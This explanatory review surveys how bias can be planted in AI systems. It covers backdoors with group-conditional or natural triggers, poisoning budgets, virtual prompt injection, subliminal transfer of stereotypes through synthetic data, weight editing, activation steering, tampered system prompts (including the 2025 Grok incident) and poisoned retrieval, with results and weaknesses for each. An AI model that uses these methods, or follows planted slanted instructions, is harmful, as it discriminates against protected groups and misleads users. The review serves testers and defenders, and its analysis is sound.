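In most of these experiments, the researchers added the trigger to the test inputs, but a real attacker would need a way to get it into real inputs. This is easy with a comment filter, because the person posting the abuse can type the trigger, but much harder with a medical image. Luo and Shu's trigger combines a faint change across the whole picture with extra words in the question, so the attacker would need control of the software that sends cases to the model, or help from someone inside the hospital. Simpler visual triggers, a small square or an altered border, left gaps of only 9 and 11 points after the updates.

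A group-conditional backdoor is less useful to an attacker who can choose which inputs carry the trigger. A corrupt loan officer who could mark only women's applications would get the same result from an ordinary backdoor. The comment poster is in a similar position and gains mainly in concealment, since scanners that catch ordinary backdoors missed most of the group-conditional ones in Xue and colleagues' tests. The group-conditional design matters most where everyone's input carries the same trigger. A lender could add an identical mark to every application, and anyone inspecting its software would find that it handled all applicants' files in the same way, because only the model would distinguish between groups.

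Some triggers work without any editing of the input. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) describes tests with seven everyday objects as triggers, and the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) lists clothing colour, accessories and background objects among the natural features that can serve as triggers. *FIDA* (2026) extends the idea to glasses, lip colour, eyebrows and facial hair. It warns that some people may match a trigger without knowing it, though its experiments did not measure how often that would happen. Such features are not equally common in every group. A backdoor triggered by a beard would affect almost only men, even if the model had learned nothing about sex. A tester who added beards to pictures of both sexes would find no difference between them in how often the backdoor was triggered, so the test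 also has to account for how common the feature is in each group in real life.

Users of image generators can type a trigger without knowing it. *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) argues that triggers for such systems should be natural words, since few users would enter an irrelevant string. Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024), in *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, used pairs of ordinary words as triggers. After they poisoned one version of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, prompts containing both "doctor" and "reading" produced a dark-skinned doctor in 80.8% of images, up from 18.2%. For prompts with neither word, the rate hardly changed, at 7.7% against 7.3%. But the backdoor also affected prompts with only one of the two words, for which the average rose from 13.2% to 32.6%. This attack changes how a group is portrayed and doesn't deny anyone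 anything, but the same technique could attach a demeaning image to a group as easily as a flattering one.

Ordinary words can also trigger bias that nobody planted. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports tests of six freely available language models acting as recruiters. Job adverts written in assertive, achievement-centred language lowered the models' scores for female candidates, and adverts with coded exclusionary wording lowered scores for non-white candidates by more. A triggered gap is therefore evidence that a model reacts harmfully to some feature of the input, but is not by itself evidence of an attack.

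### How much poison the attack needs

The main experiments poisoned 10% to 15% of the training data. Jigsaw has 180,487 training comments, so 15% is about 27,000. The attacker in Xue and colleagues' scenario also controls the labels. Someone who only posts comments online could hardly supply that many and would not normally control their labels, but an insider or the dataset's publisher could do both.

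Poisoning 1% of the Jigsaw data, about 1,800 comments, still produced a triggered gap of 22.6 points, and clean accuracy was 89.1%, almost the same as without an attack. For the face images, Zheng and colleagues measured a gap of 28.8 points at 1%. The backdoor is less selective at that level, and in the Jigsaw test it also worked on 42% of triggered comments about other groups. The attackers had tuned the triggers used to get these figures. When Xue and colleagues poisoned 15% of the data but tuned the trigger on a different type of model from the victim's, the gap was 35 to 38 points instead of 45.5. A one-word trigger gave a gap of 21.0 points, and a trigger made of a particular sentence structure gave 20.8.

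Percentages can mislead when datasets differ so much in size. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) explains that outsiders can alter web content before developers collect it for training. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of a collection of 400 million images at about $60. That share is 40,000 images, more than the 27,000 comments. Naseh and colleagues used only 400 poisoned images, which they priced at $13 to $18, and the bias remained well above normal when those images made up 0.2% of the training set.

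For language models, the number of poisoned documents may matter more than their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish, although the largest model had over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. One hundred were not enough. The number of poisoned examples also mattered most when they fine-tuned finished models. But none of their backdoors depended on a group. To plant a group-conditional backdoor, an attacker has to teach the model an exception as well as a rule, which may well take more examples, so 250 is not a safe estimate for planted bias.

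The poisoning rate hardly limits a supplier who trains the model before publishing it, as in Luo and Shu's scenario.

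## Biased fine-tuning and synthetic data in language models

Most organisations fine-tune an existing large language model rather than train one from scratch. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a much smaller set of examples, usually requests paired with the answers it should learn to give. A bank might use a few thousand past exchanges with customers. Because the model already writes fluently, a modest number of examples can change how it answers.

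Developers often get these examples from another model instead of from people. Such text is called synthetic data, the model that generates it is the teacher, and the model trained on it is the student. Developers also download or buy synthetic data, and may then know little about the teacher.

Anyone who supplies fine-tuning examples can slant them openly, for instance by making every answer about one subject hostile. A reviewer who reads those answers might notice. A teacher model can also pass on a bias through text that never mentions the subject, and reading that text doesn't reveal the bias.

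### Hostile answers on a chosen topic

The open kind of attack has a standard form that dates from 2023. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, trained a model to behave as if every request on one topic ended with an extra instruction that the user never wrote, such as an instruction to describe a politician negatively. If T is the set of requests about the topic and p is the unwritten instruction, the model M should behave as follows:

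- M(x) = the answer to x followed by p, if x is in T
- M(x) = the answer to x alone, otherwise

The backdoor's trigger is a topic, so ordinary users activate it just by asking about that topic. The poisoned examples pair normal requests with slanted answers and leave out the instruction that produced the slant.

Yan and colleagues tested the attack on Alpaca, an early open model with seven billion parameters, trained on 52,000 synthetic examples. They replaced 520 of the examples (1%) with slanted ones and had ChatGPT rate the model's answers to 200 new questions on each topic. For comparison, they also explicitly told a model trained without the slanted examples to be negative.

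| Topic | Negative answers, clean model | Clean model told to be negative | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% | 11% | 44.5% |
| OpenAI | 6% | 21% | 72% |
| Abortion | 10% | 25.5% | 32% |

With only 52 slanted examples, 40% of the answers about Biden were still negative. The quality of answers to general requests hardly changed, but on questions about Biden it fell from 7.3 to 5.3 out of 10. Yan and colleagues read the slanted answers and found the bias hard to identify without checking outside sources.

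In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (February 2026), Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues considered a stronger attacker, who builds the model and can poison any share of its training data. They ran more than 1,000 evaluations, mainly on a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, with 5% to 100% of the data poisoned. They compared topic triggers with triggers made of particular words, and used another model to score the negativity of each answer from 0 to 1. The unpoisoned model scored 0.13.

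Topic triggers were generally better than word triggers at producing negative bias. Virtual prompt injection averaged 0.37 or 0.48, depending on the layout of the poisoned answers, while the two word-triggered attacks averaged between 0.17 and 0.22. But the attacks also used different models to write the slanted answers, GPT-4 for virtual prompt injection and the much weaker Llama 2 for the others. Ordinary fine-tuning on Llama 2's own slanted answers averaged 0.21, no better than the word triggers, and had almost no effect until every training example was poisoned. A third topic-based method, which trains the model to prefer slanted answers to its original ones, averaged 0.26 to 0.29. In three of its runs against Biden, the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 46% to about 20%, a drop any buyer would notice.

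None of the attacks produced much positive bias. The lowest negativity score that Das and colleagues recorded was 0.10, only 0.03 below the clean model's. They suggest that positive answers are harder to train, and support this with perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. Perplexity was 6.1 to 7.5 for the positive training answers and 5.4 to 6.0 for the negative ones. The scoring may be just as much of a cause, because the judge was told to give 0 to any answer without negativity, so a neutral answer and a glowing one could get the same score. The result is therefore weak evidence that an attacker would struggle to make a model favour one group.

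The three topics in these two studies, Biden, OpenAI and abortion, are not protected groups, though abortion affects women in particular. A slanted opinion of a politician can mislead voters, but it doesn't make a model treat two job applicants differently. An attacker could instead target a religion or a nationality. Safety training may make it harder to turn a model against such groups than against a company, so the success rates above are not estimates for planted discrimination. Das and colleagues also tried two ways of removing the backdoors. Both weakened them but had drawbacks.

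### How unrelated text can carry a bias

In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a trait from its teacher through text that has no apparent connection with the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual demonstration. A researcher instructs the teacher to love cats, asks it to continue lists of numbers, and filters out any output that contains anything other than numbers. The student trains on 10,000 of these lists without seeing the instruction, and then names cats as its favourite animal more often than before.

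The instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026) traced the effect to the few places in the text where the instruction changed the teacher's choice. When they left those places out of the training, most of the transfer disappeared.

A more general account, in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026), treats the effect as many weak correlations adding up. It rests on an approximate regularity in language models:

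log P(r | p, s) ≈ ψ(s) · φ(p, r)

Here p is a request, r a response and s a standing instruction. The instruction corresponds to a direction, ψ(s), and each pair of request and response corresponds to a position, φ(p, r). The further a response lies along the instruction's direction, the more probable it is under that instruction. Text written under a biased instruction therefore leans slightly in the biased direction, even if no single piece of it expresses the bias.

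Suppose each example pushes the student model towards a stereotype by 0.05 units, while the rest of the example pushes it at random by about 1 unit either way. The push towards the stereotype is too small to detect in a single example. Over 3,700 examples, those pushes add up to 185 units, while the random ones mostly cancel and leave about 61 units, the square root of 3,700. Lecture notes from MIT suggest that this kind of fine-tuning mostly amplifies the model's existing tendencies and adds little new information.

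### Planting a stereotype without naming the group

Cho, Kim and colleagues (August 2026) tested in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* whether the route that carried a harmless, easily measured preference for cats could also carry a chosen stereotype about people. They deliberately weakened a teacher model's safety training, gave the model a stereotype as if it were fact, and then had it respond to ordinary creative-writing and programming requests.

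The researchers removed every text that named the target group, and a second model discarded any that referred to it indirectly. The examples left in the anti-Muslim sets include a romance between two teenagers with magic powers and a function that converts letters to capitals. Two content-safety programs screened about 30,000 of the remaining texts and flagged a few hundred, mostly for things like violence in horror stories. They flagged none for the planted stereotype.

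The students then trained on this text, with up to 3,700 examples for each stereotype in the creative-writing tests. Cho and colleagues measured the result with BBQ questions that give no grounds for choosing a group. If s is the number of stereotyped answers and a the number of answers that go against the stereotype, the bias score is

score = 100 × (1 − accuracy) × (s − a) / (s + a)

If a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, 40 with the stereotype and 20 against it, its score is 100 × 0.6 × 20/60 = 20. Every wrong answer goes either with or against the stereotype, so the score is the number of answers with the stereotype minus the number against it, per 100 questions. A score of zero can mean that the model made no mistakes or that its mistakes were evenly split between the two.

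The table shows the change in this score after fine-tuning.

| Planted stereotype | Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | Mistral (7 billion) | OLMo 2 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims are dangerous | +46.3 | +35.4 | +26.8 |
| Poor people are lazy | +21.9 | +7.6 | +7.7 |
| Black people are more athletic than intelligent | +16.6 | +14.5 | +8.9 |
| Men are better leaders | +16.0 | +20.6 | +22.3 |
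| Average, creative writing | +25.2 | +19.5 | +16.4 |
| Average, code | +15.8 | +2.5 | +5.5 |

The first four rows are for creative writing. Across the three models, code raised the score by an average of 7.9 points.

These figures slightly overstate the attack's effect, because most are the highest values reached at any stage of training. After three passes through the creative writing, the averages were 21.6, 19.3 and 13.5 points. The effect of code was also less stable; in Llama, it shrank from 13.2 points after three passes to 4.5 after six. The scores for Muslims are all multiples of 1/82, which suggests that each is based on about 82 questions. That is enough questions to take a rise of 46 points seriously, but too few to draw conclusions from a rise of two or three.

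The questions did not always match the planted stereotype. For race, the planted stereotype was about sport and intelligence, but the sample question Cho and colleagues give is about who probably committed a crime. Planting one stereotype may therefore strengthen others about the same group, and a tester who checks only the suspected one could underestimate the harm.

### How narrowly the bias fell on its target

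The change was often specific to the target group. After three passes, Llama's score rose by 31.7 points for Muslims and fell by an average of 3.0 for other religions. Mistral's score rose by 35.4 points for Muslims and by an average of 2.5 for other religions, and OLMo's rose by 22.0 and 5.0. The change was less specific for other stereotypes. When Cho and colleagues planted the idea that men are better leaders, Llama's score rose by 16.0 points for men and by 8.4 for other genders. They report this comparison for only eight of the twelve combinations of model and stereotype.

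The bias also appeared when the model wrote freely instead of choosing from a list. GPT-4o rated answers from Llama students for bias towards the planted stereotype on a scale of 0 to 100, and Cho and colleagues counted scores of 50 or more as biased. The share of biased answers rose from 20.4% to 46.8% for religion, from 20.4% to 70.0% for race, and from 18.8% to 80.4% for poverty. Religion had produced by far the largest change on BBQ but the smallest here, so neither kind of test can replace the other.

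Cho and colleagues also tried to plant the opposite ideas, for example that Black people are academic or that poor people are diligent. The share of answers counted as biased then rose by only 2.4 to 4.6 points. They take any rise as evidence that the attack adds a bias instead of uncovering one. But such a small rise fits the uncovering explanation at least as well, since a stereotype already common in a model's original training text would be easier to amplify than its opposite. The cut-off score of 50 for counting an answer as biased may also have lowered these figures. One answer that guessed a Black child was busy studying scored 46 and so was not counted.

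### Did general ability really stay the same?

Cho and colleagues state that the attack barely affected general ability, so ordinary performance tests would miss it. They report that Llama's accuracy fell by 0.12 on a science test, 0.09 on school mathematics and 0.04 on programming. The heading for these figures gives the unit as percentage points, which would make all three changes negligible.

That unit is probably wrong. The programming test has fewer than 1,000 problems, so one extra mistake should lower the score by at least 0.1 percentage points, more than any change listed for that test. If the figures are fractions, Llama lost 12 points on science, 9 on mathematics and 4 on programming, and OLMo lost 10 on science. Cho and colleagues don't give the scores before and after training, which would settle the question, so the claim that ability was unchanged is unreliable. A developer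 who saw a 12-point drop would know that something had gone wrong in fine-tuning, but not that the problem was a bias against Muslims.

### The conditions for transmission

Cho and colleagues name three conditions that made the attack work: a teacher with weakened safety training, a kind of writing that allows some freedom, and a student from the same model family as the teacher.

The evidence for the first is strong. After three passes, creative writing from an ordinary teacher lowered Llama's average bias score by 3.4 points, while text from the weakened teacher raised it by 21.6. Weakening the teacher without giving it a stereotype raised the score by only 4.7 points, without targeting any particular group. This control matters because the weakened teacher's writing was not entirely harmless. One text in the set for the race stereotype advised a horror writer to build a story on stereotypes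 about ethnic groups. Harmful content of this kind might explain the 4.7 points, but hardly the other 17. How the teacher was weakened seemed to matter little. A second method raised the score for Muslims by 50.0 points, compared with 46.3 for the first.

The evidence for the second condition is that creative writing carried more bias than code, and mathematics carried none that Cho and colleagues could measure, with scores rising by at most 2.5 points. They reason that a worked solution leaves the teacher few choices of wording in which a signal could accumulate. However, the mathematics data came from larger teachers, and two of the three students were Qwen models not used in the main creative-writing tests, so the subject was not the only difference. Llama's scores fell after training on mathematics, by as much as 26.8 points for Muslims, so BBQ scores can evidently change a lot for reasons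 other than the transfer of a stereotype.

The effect was usually stronger when the teacher and student came from the same model family. Mistral's average score rose 19.3 points with text from a Mistral teacher and 6.6 with text from a Llama teacher. The Llama text lowered OLMo's average by 2.7 points, but it eventually raised Mistral's score for Muslims by 23.2 points. A larger student, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, was an exception. Its score for Muslims rose 23.2 points with Llama's text but only 11.0 with text from its own family. Using a teacher from a different family therefore doesn't rule out the attack.

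Qwen3's scores for the other three stereotypes changed little, by between −6.2 and +3.4 points. Before the attack, it correctly declined to choose a group in 94% to 100% of the questions, while Llama did so in 30% to 40%. Cho and colleagues argue that this left Qwen3's score little room to move, but it seems more likely that Qwen3 was harder to bias toward these stereotypes. A model that answers every question correctly scores zero, and its score could rise as far as 100 if it began to choose stereotypes.

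### How fragile is the effect?

Cho and colleagues trained all their student models with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute than training all the weights. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning from number lists was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Whether it always disappears under full training is disputed, because other training settings also affect the result.

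The system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes each conversation, also made a large difference. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model told to love wolves. The trained model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when training and testing used the same system prompt, but in 12.9% when the test used an empty one, close to the 8.9% recorded before training. Schrodi and colleagues likewise found that rewording the prompts usually suppressed the effect. A tester should therefore use the system prompt that the deployed model will have, and ideally also the one from its fine-tuning, since a bias could appear under only one of them.

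These results may not carry over fully from numbers to stories. Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning from numbers in Llama 3.1, the model in which Cho and colleagues measured their largest average rise. A teacher model can express a trait in many more ways in stories than in three-digit numbers. Cho and colleagues also tried a statistical test for whole datasets, and it flagged some of the biased ones.

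### How many documents a large model needs

Developers usually mix data from several sources, so the risk also depends on how much of the mixture has to be bad. In the best-known result, Souly and colleagues used 250 poisoned documents to make models of several sizes produce gibberish. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

They found a similar pattern with two other backdoors. One switched a model's output from English to German, and its success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen rather than their share of the data. The other made a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on its success.

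None of these experiments measured bias, and Souly and colleagues did not establish whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned data. They also did not test whether a backdoor from a model's original training survives the safety training that commercial models later receive. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor.

The closest results for language models concern opinions. Yan and colleagues changed what a model wrote about a politician with 52 poisoned examples, but they did not vary the amount of clean data to test whether the number of poisoned examples or their share mattered. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used innocuous-looking data in *Phantom Transfer*. They found that the share of poisoned examples mattered and the number did not, and that the planted sentiment transferred between model families. One of their targets was a religion, Catholicism,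 though the sentiment was favourable.

This matters for Cho and colleagues' results because their student models trained only on text from the biased teacher. If the spread of hidden stereotypes also depends on the share of biased examples, a developer who takes a tenth of its examples from a bad supplier faces a smaller risk than the 16 to 25 points in their main results suggest. If it depends on the number instead, mixing in clean text would offer little protection. Cho and colleagues did not test such mixtures. Naseh and colleagues used 400 images to change how an image generator portrayed doctors. Their study is a closer match in subject, since the change affected the depiction of a racial group, but it is not a reliable guide to how many documents a language model would need.

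## Changes made after training: edited weights, instructions and retrieved documents

An attacker can bias a finished model without touching its training data. Suppose a bank runs a loan assistant on a downloaded language model. A contractor hosts it, the bank's staff write its standing instructions, and it looks up lending rules in a shared folder. Someone who can change the model file, the contractor's software, the instructions or the folder could make the assistant treat one group of applicants worse. A tester should look for evidence in different places depending on which of these the attacker changed.

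### Edited weights

Knowledge editing changes one fact in a finished model without retraining it, and developers use it to correct errors. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, used it to insert stereotypes. They write an edit as

e = (s, r, o, o*)

where s is the subject, r the relation, o the old answer and o* the new one. In one edit, the subject is a poor performer in maths, the relation is gender, and the answer changes from "unknown" to "female".

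The edited models were tested on short scenes that give no grounds for an answer. In one, a girl and a boy join a maths class, and the model is asked for the gender of the poor performer. The table shows how often the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 gave the planted answer before and after the edit.

| Method | Gender | Gender, reworded question | Race | Race, reworded question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
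| Rewriting one stored association (ROME) | 44% → 92% | 52% → 72% | 15% → 100% | 30% → 93% |
| Fine-tuning a single layer | 44% → 92% | 52% → 92% | 15% → 100% | 30% → 100% |
| Putting the sentence in the prompt | 44% → 64% | 52% → 76% | 15% → 63% | 30% → 82% |

The results are based on 25 scenes for gender and 27 for race, and they varied between the five models. Fine-tuning one layer of a Mistral model increased how often it gave the planted gender answer only from 20% to 28%.

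A single edit also changed answers about unrelated groups. Inserting one gender stereotype into Llama 3 with ROME raised the model's average bias score on BBQ for race, religion and sexual orientation as well as for gender. The size of the change depended heavily on which stereotype was inserted. Across five gender stereotypes, the standard deviation of the race score was 11.6 points with ROME and 21.8 with single-layer fine-tuning.

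However, this score counts every answer other than "unknown" as biased, whichever group the model picks. An edit that replaces "unknown" with "female" may just make the model more likely to guess. The experiment therefore shows that one edit can make a model choose between groups without evidence, but not that it biases the model against any particular group unrelated to the edit. A score that separated stereotyped answers from their opposites, like the one Cho and colleagues used, could have tested that.

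Anyone who republishes an open model could make such an edit, and so could an employee with write access to the stored weights. Ordinary performance tests would probably miss it. After ROME inserted a stereotype, Llama 3's scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by less than half a point on average. By comparison, harmless edits that corrected false facts lowered one of those scores by 2.5 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that users would struggle to detect a malicious edit, but they considered only these general tests. Their results suggest that running BBQ before and after delivery would often reveal a change. Comparing the model file with a trusted original would also show the altered weights.

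### Steering a model while it runs

An attacker can get a similar effect without changing the file. Each layer of a language model passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. The software that runs the model can add a fixed pattern to those numbers to push the output in a chosen direction. Researchers call this steering, and developers also use it to reduce bias.

Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues tested steering on diffusion language models in *Noise Out, Bias In* (2026). These models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps, recalculating the likely words each time. Software with access to the model's internal activity can therefore check how probable the attacker's answer has become and strengthen or weaken the steering before the answer is final.

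This feedback matters because some questions need a stronger push than others. If one question needs a strength of 2 and another needs 5, but a constant 5 would garble the answer to the first, no single setting works for both.

The main test used 400 BBQ questions in which one option was a Black person and another was someone from a different group. The researchers asked each question three times with the options in different positions. They measured

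g = P(model picks the attacker's chosen group) − P(model picks the other group)

The table shows the results for LLaDA, a model with eight billion parameters.

| | Picks Black option | Picks other group | Declines | Unusable answer | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 12.8% | 11.0% | 76.3% | 0% | 1.8 |
| Constant, at the same average strength as feedback | 22.2% | 18.7% | 38.3% | 20.8% | 3.5 |
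| Constant, at the best strength found | 34.8% | 30.3% | 32.6% | 2.3% | 4.6 |
| Feedback | 30.4% | 13.8% | 48.1% | 7.8% | 16.7 |

Constant steering mostly made the model guess more in both directions, whereas feedback made it favour one answer. Even when the constant for each question was set to the average strength that feedback had applied to that question, the gap was only 8.4 points.

The gap shows how often the model names a group, not whether being named is harmful. A second test measured harm more directly, using SocialStigmaQA questions in which one answer expresses a stigma. Steering raised the share of stigmatising answers from 17.6% to 58.1%. But it also shifted answers to 111 prompts that did not mention the racial descriptions under test, so it was pushing the model towards an answer, not specifically towards racial stigma.

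The BBQ effect also varied with the order of the answers and the group targeted. The gap was 39.5 points when the Black option came first and averaged 5.3 when it came second or third, so a tester who used only one order could badly misjudge the effect. When the researchers aimed the attack at other groups, the gap reached 22.3 points for Arab people and 31.8 for old people. Attempts to target Asian, Latino and white people produced too many unusable answers, and Hashmi and colleagues count them as failures.

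On a second LLaDA model, constant steering produced a larger gap than feedback did, 25.6 points against 23.3. On the Dream model, feedback raised the gap only from 3.3 to 7.5 points. In all these tests, the attacker knew which answer letter belonged to the chosen group. It is unknown whether the method works in ordinary conversation, where no single letter stands for the answer.

This attack requires control of part of the serving software, which a hosting contractor or an intruder might have. It doesn't change the weights or instructions, so an audit of the stored model finds nothing. The extra code would be in the serving software, and the live service's answers may also show signs of the attack. On the main model, refusals to choose fell from 76% to 48%, and some answers were unusable, when none had been before. A tester can look for both changes without knowing which group the attacker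 chose, but neither is certain to appear. The second LLaDA model declined far less often than before but gave no unusable answers. On Dream, where the bias was small, neither rate changed noticeably.

### Hidden instructions

A system prompt is much easier to change than activations, because it is ordinary text. The company that develops a model and the company that deploys it may each write standing instructions, which users usually don't see.

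Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, studied how such text can affect groups even when nobody intends harm. They told six commercial models from 2024 that the user belonged to one of 50 groups, either in the system prompt or in the user's own message. The models then described all 50 groups to each kind of user. For each described group j, the researchers measured

Bⱼ = maxᵢ sᵢⱼ − minᵢ sᵢⱼ

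where sᵢⱼ is the negativity of the description given to a user from group i. If a model's description of centrists scored 0.1 for one audience and 0.6 for another, B would be 0.5.

On average, this range was wider with the system prompt than with the user's message in five of the six models. The difference was largest in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 0.335, and close to zero in GPT-4o mini. For example, Claude described centrists as defenders of inequality when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, but described them neutrally when the user's message gave the same information.

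But the system prompt also included an instruction to answer in a way that stayed true to the user's identity, and the user's message did not. That instruction, rather than position, could explain much of the difference. It probably also explains why Gemini 1.5 Pro answered a question about organ transplants in imitation dialect when told in the system prompt that the user was Black. In that answer, the model also swapped the second and third of the four patients in its ranking.

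The transplant question came from a set of 40 tasks in which the models ranked four cases by priority. In five of the six models, system prompts moved the rankings further from the original order than user messages did. The group label described the person asking, not the people being ranked. A changed ranking therefore shows that a line of hidden text about the user can alter a decision that has nothing to do with that user, but it does not show that the model treated candidates from one group worse.

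None of this tested a malicious instruction. The last row of the table on edited models comes closer, because Chen and colleagues put the stereotype into the prompt instead of editing the weights. This raised the rate of the planted answer to between 96% and 100% in the four models other than Llama 3. It affected answers about unrelated groups much less than the weight edits did. Instructions do not always work this well, as Yan and colleagues found when they told a clean model to be negative.

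Anyone who can edit the system prompt can make such a change, including an employee of the developer or the deploying company. The evidence is the text of the prompt and any record of who changed it. Asking the model about its instructions is a poor substitute for reading them because, as Neumann and colleagues point out, some system prompts tell the model to keep them confidential. They recommend that auditors examine the prompts directly, so an outside tester should ask for every layer of instructions that the live system uses.

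### The change to Grok's instructions in May 2025

The best-known case of tampering with instructions involved Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, it began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. One user had asked about a baseball player's salary, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, and another had asked how many times HBO had changed its name, according to SpaceDaily.

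xAI's explanation, which 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) quotes, was that someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI added that the change had bypassed its review process, and it promised new checks on employees who edit the prompt, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). The company did not say what had happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted. It had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February, and after the May incident the system prompts appeared on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, The Decoder (2025) reported.

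This account comes from xAI, the company responsible for Grok. One reply Grok generated for a user included the claim that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic. The reply is weak evidence because a model's statements about its own instructions are unreliable, and it does not identify who made the change.

If xAI's account is right, one person can change a widely used chatbot's answers within hours, without retraining it and despite a review process. Users noticed this change because Grok raised the subject in conversations about baseball and television. An instruction to judge one group's job applications a little more harshly would produce no such off-topic replies, so the incident is not evidence that this kind of tampering is easy to detect.

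The company has acknowledged that someone tampered with Grok's instructions, but the incident is not a documented case of planted discrimination. Grok's outputs spread a false and racially inflammatory claim, and people could reasonably call them racist propaganda. But the published examples don't show Grok treating users or applicants of one race worse than those of another, and nobody measured whether it did.

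Two other Grok episodes are easy to confuse with this one. Grok also questioned the number of people killed in the Holocaust that month, and when The Decoder reported this, xAI had not said whether the same change was responsible. In July, Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed a directive from its instructions, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). That output was more plainly hostile to a group, but a directive that a company adopts deliberately and openly is not tampering, however harmful its effects.

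### Poisoned documents

Many deployed models look up documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A program called an encoder turns the user's question into a list of numbers, and the system finds documents with similar lists. The system adds those documents to the model's prompt, and the model then writes its answer. An attacker can change the documents, the encoder or both.

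*Your RAG is Unfair* (Bagwe, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that changes both the encoder and the document collection. The attacker publishes a backdoored encoder on a public site and waits for developers to adopt it. The attacker later gets biased documents into the victim's collection through web pages, data suppliers or internal uploads. When a question about the target group contains the trigger, the encoder treats it as similar to material that expresses the stereotype, and the system retrieves the planted documents.

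The table shows the success rate of this attack, called BiasRAG. The success rate is how much more often the attacked system's answers contained words from a list of biased terms than an unaltered system's answers did.

| | Target group, with trigger | Other groups, with trigger | Target group, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack, free writing | 90.1% | 6.9% | 22.0% |
| Full attack, BBQ questions | 75.1% | 12.7% | 15.2% |
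| Biased documents only, free writing | 59.2% | – | 49.3% |
| Backdoored encoder only, free writing | 61.3% | – | 54.1% |

With biased documents alone, the trigger made little difference, so a tester asking ordinary questions about the group would have a good chance of seeing the bias. The full attack was stronger and better hidden, although 22% without the trigger is still high. These figures need some caution because an answer that quoted a stereotype in order to reject it would count as a success, and because the researchers in one place describe the last column as a measure of accuracy.

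The paper reports that the attack reduces usefulness by less than 0.6%, but its detailed results show larger losses. Accuracy fell by 2.2 points in free writing and by 7.8 points on BBQ questions, and the encoder's accuracy in finding the right documents for ordinary questions fell by 8 points. A developer who compared the encoder with a trusted one might notice this last drop.

Bagwe and colleagues also tried three defences: rewording the questions, filtering the documents and removing text with unusual wording. None lowered the attack's success rate by more than about two percentage points. However, the success rate before any defence was 59.2%, the same as for biased documents alone, so the test may not have included the encoder backdoor.

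An attacker who poisons only the retrieved documents needs the least access. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) describes an attack called BRRA, which adds plausible biased documents to a collection without needing to see inside the system. The attacker then adds documents based on the system's biased answers, which reinforces the bias. Wiki editors, data suppliers and staff who upload files may all have enough access to do this.

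The planted documents stay in the collection unless someone removes them, and a tester can look for them in a log of what the system retrieved for each answer. A backdoored encoder is harder to trace because there may be no clean version to compare it with if the attacker was its original publisher.

A retrieval system can give unequal answers even if nobody has poisoned it. *No Free Lunch* (2025) reports that retrieval led to biased answers even when the researchers had removed unfair material from the documents. *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found that, in systems nobody had tampered with, 28.5% of changes to a demographic detail in the question caused a fairness violation in what the system retrieved. Details about race had the largest effect and details about age the smallest.

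### When the attacker changes nothing

In *Everyone's a little bit racist* (October 2026), Cerreta and Costa sorted photographs of faces by race, age and sex using a public filter that labels images as normal or unsafe for work. Their attack leaves the model and everything it depends on unchanged. The attacker lays the same pattern of colour and distortion over every photograph, sends the altered photographs to the filter and reads its two labels as two demographic groups.

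An automated search found the patterns by trial and error, using only the filter's normal inputs and outputs. Each search took about five hours on one computer. The best pattern distinguished Black faces from white ones with 86% accuracy, while two other searches for the same task reached 73% and 84%. Accuracy was only 64% to 66% for sex and for whether a person was over 25, compared with 50% for guessing. Combining three patterns raised accuracy to 87% for race, 69% for sex and 68% for age.

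The filter's other users get the same results as before. The harm comes from how the attacker uses the sorted photographs, for example to screen out applicants of one race while appearing to check for indecent images. The filter's owner could then get the blame.

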